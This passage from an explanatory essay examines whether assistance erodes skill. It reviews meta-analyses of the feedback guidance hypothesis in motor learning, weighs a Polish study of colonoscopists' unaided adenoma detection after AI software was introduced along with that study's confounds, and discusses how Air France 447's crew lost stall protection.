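The guidance hypothesis became a standard textbook principle, but later reviews have found little support for its main prediction about feedback. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or in delayed tests.

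*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* reached a similar result with 37 studies, using a method registered in advance. People who had received less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and by 0.21 in tests about a day later. An advantage of 0.21 would put the average person in that group ahead of about 58 percent of those with constant feedback. The hypothesis predicts an increase over time, but this one could easily be chance.

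These reviews don't show that the effect is absent. McKay and colleagues found that the experiments had far too few participants to detect effects of a realistic size. Schmidt and Shapiro's experiment had 16 people in each group, so a true difference would have to be about one standard deviation to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. Both reviews also concern feedback about results, so they provide little evidence about physical guidance.

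For more complex skills, constant help sometimes leads to better performance after the help stops. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) had 27 people practise slalom movements on a ski simulator for two days. Some received feedback during the movement about when they applied force, which experts do relatively late. On the third day, nobody received feedback. The people who had received it on every attempt timed their force more like experts than those who had never received any, and those who had received it on half of their attempts came in between.

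Physical guidance can help too. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* describes a joystick that improved children's steering by guiding their hands as they learned to drive a wheelchair. The researchers suggest that this guidance teaches timing, such as when to begin a turn. If so, guidance helps when it gives learners information they can use later, and a device that merely stops the hand at the right place may teach little. Policies that learned to copy their shield near obstacles benefited in a similar way.

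### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known recent study of lost protection is of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, which protects the patient if the doctor overlooks something. Doctors are often judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

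*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the change with unaided ones in the three months after it. Their search of the medical literature had found no earlier research on this deskilling risk.

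| Period and type of colonoscopy | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. That means doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

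#### The main objection

Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors at these centres to work with or without AI. They also had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same six months, so anything else that changed in late 2021 could have lowered the rate.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients of the same age and sex, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers name this as a possible source of error. They also lacked data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel.

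The rate with AI, in the last row of the table, is another reason for doubt. If the doctors had got worse only at working without AI, this rate should have been at least as high as their old unaided rate, and probably higher, since a review of 20 randomised trials put the benefit of such software at about 8 percentage points. It was 25.3 percent, about 3 points below the old unaided rate of 28.4 percent. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the patients or the workload had changed.

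Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the randomised trials may also have done worse than usual on the colonoscopies without AI, in which case these figures would overstate how useful the software is. Only a comparison with doctors who never use AI could settle this.

#### Lost skill or less care?

Even if AI caused the whole decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because it would be odd for these doctors to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They also kept practising unaided, without AI in almost half of their colonoscopies after the change.

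It seems more likely that the doctors searched less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A habit of waiting for the software's marks could carry over to days without the software, much as drivers kept following closely after leaving the convoy. Data on examination times and eye movements on unaided days would help test this, because a doctor who has lost skill may look just as long and still miss a growth.

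Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The team recommends randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order.

### Air France 447

Pilots of modern Airbus aircraft fly with something very like a safety shield. Normally, the computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air, however far the pilot pulls back the stick, so that the aircraft doesn't stall (lose the lift that keeps it up). On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost that protection over the Atlantic.

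Ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, according to the July 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The copilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. At one point the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

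The BEA's list of causes doesn't include pilots pulling too hard because they were used to the protection, and the investigators had no way to compare these pilots with others who had never flown with it. Such reliance could still have contributed. With the protection on, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling, so a hard pull and a very hard pull may have the same result, as with action aliasing in a policy. A pilot used to this might well pull too hard once the protection is gone.

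The agency put more weight on gaps in the crew's training. The copilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings there, and their training had given them little exposure to stalls. The BEA also lists other factors, including the shock of the sudden disconnection, the lack of a clear display of the speed problem, and the difficulty of understanding what the change of mode meant. The last factor directly concerns the missing protection, but it describes pilots who may not have realized the protection was gone, rather than pilots who had grown careless because of it.

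Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise in a similar way and landed safely.
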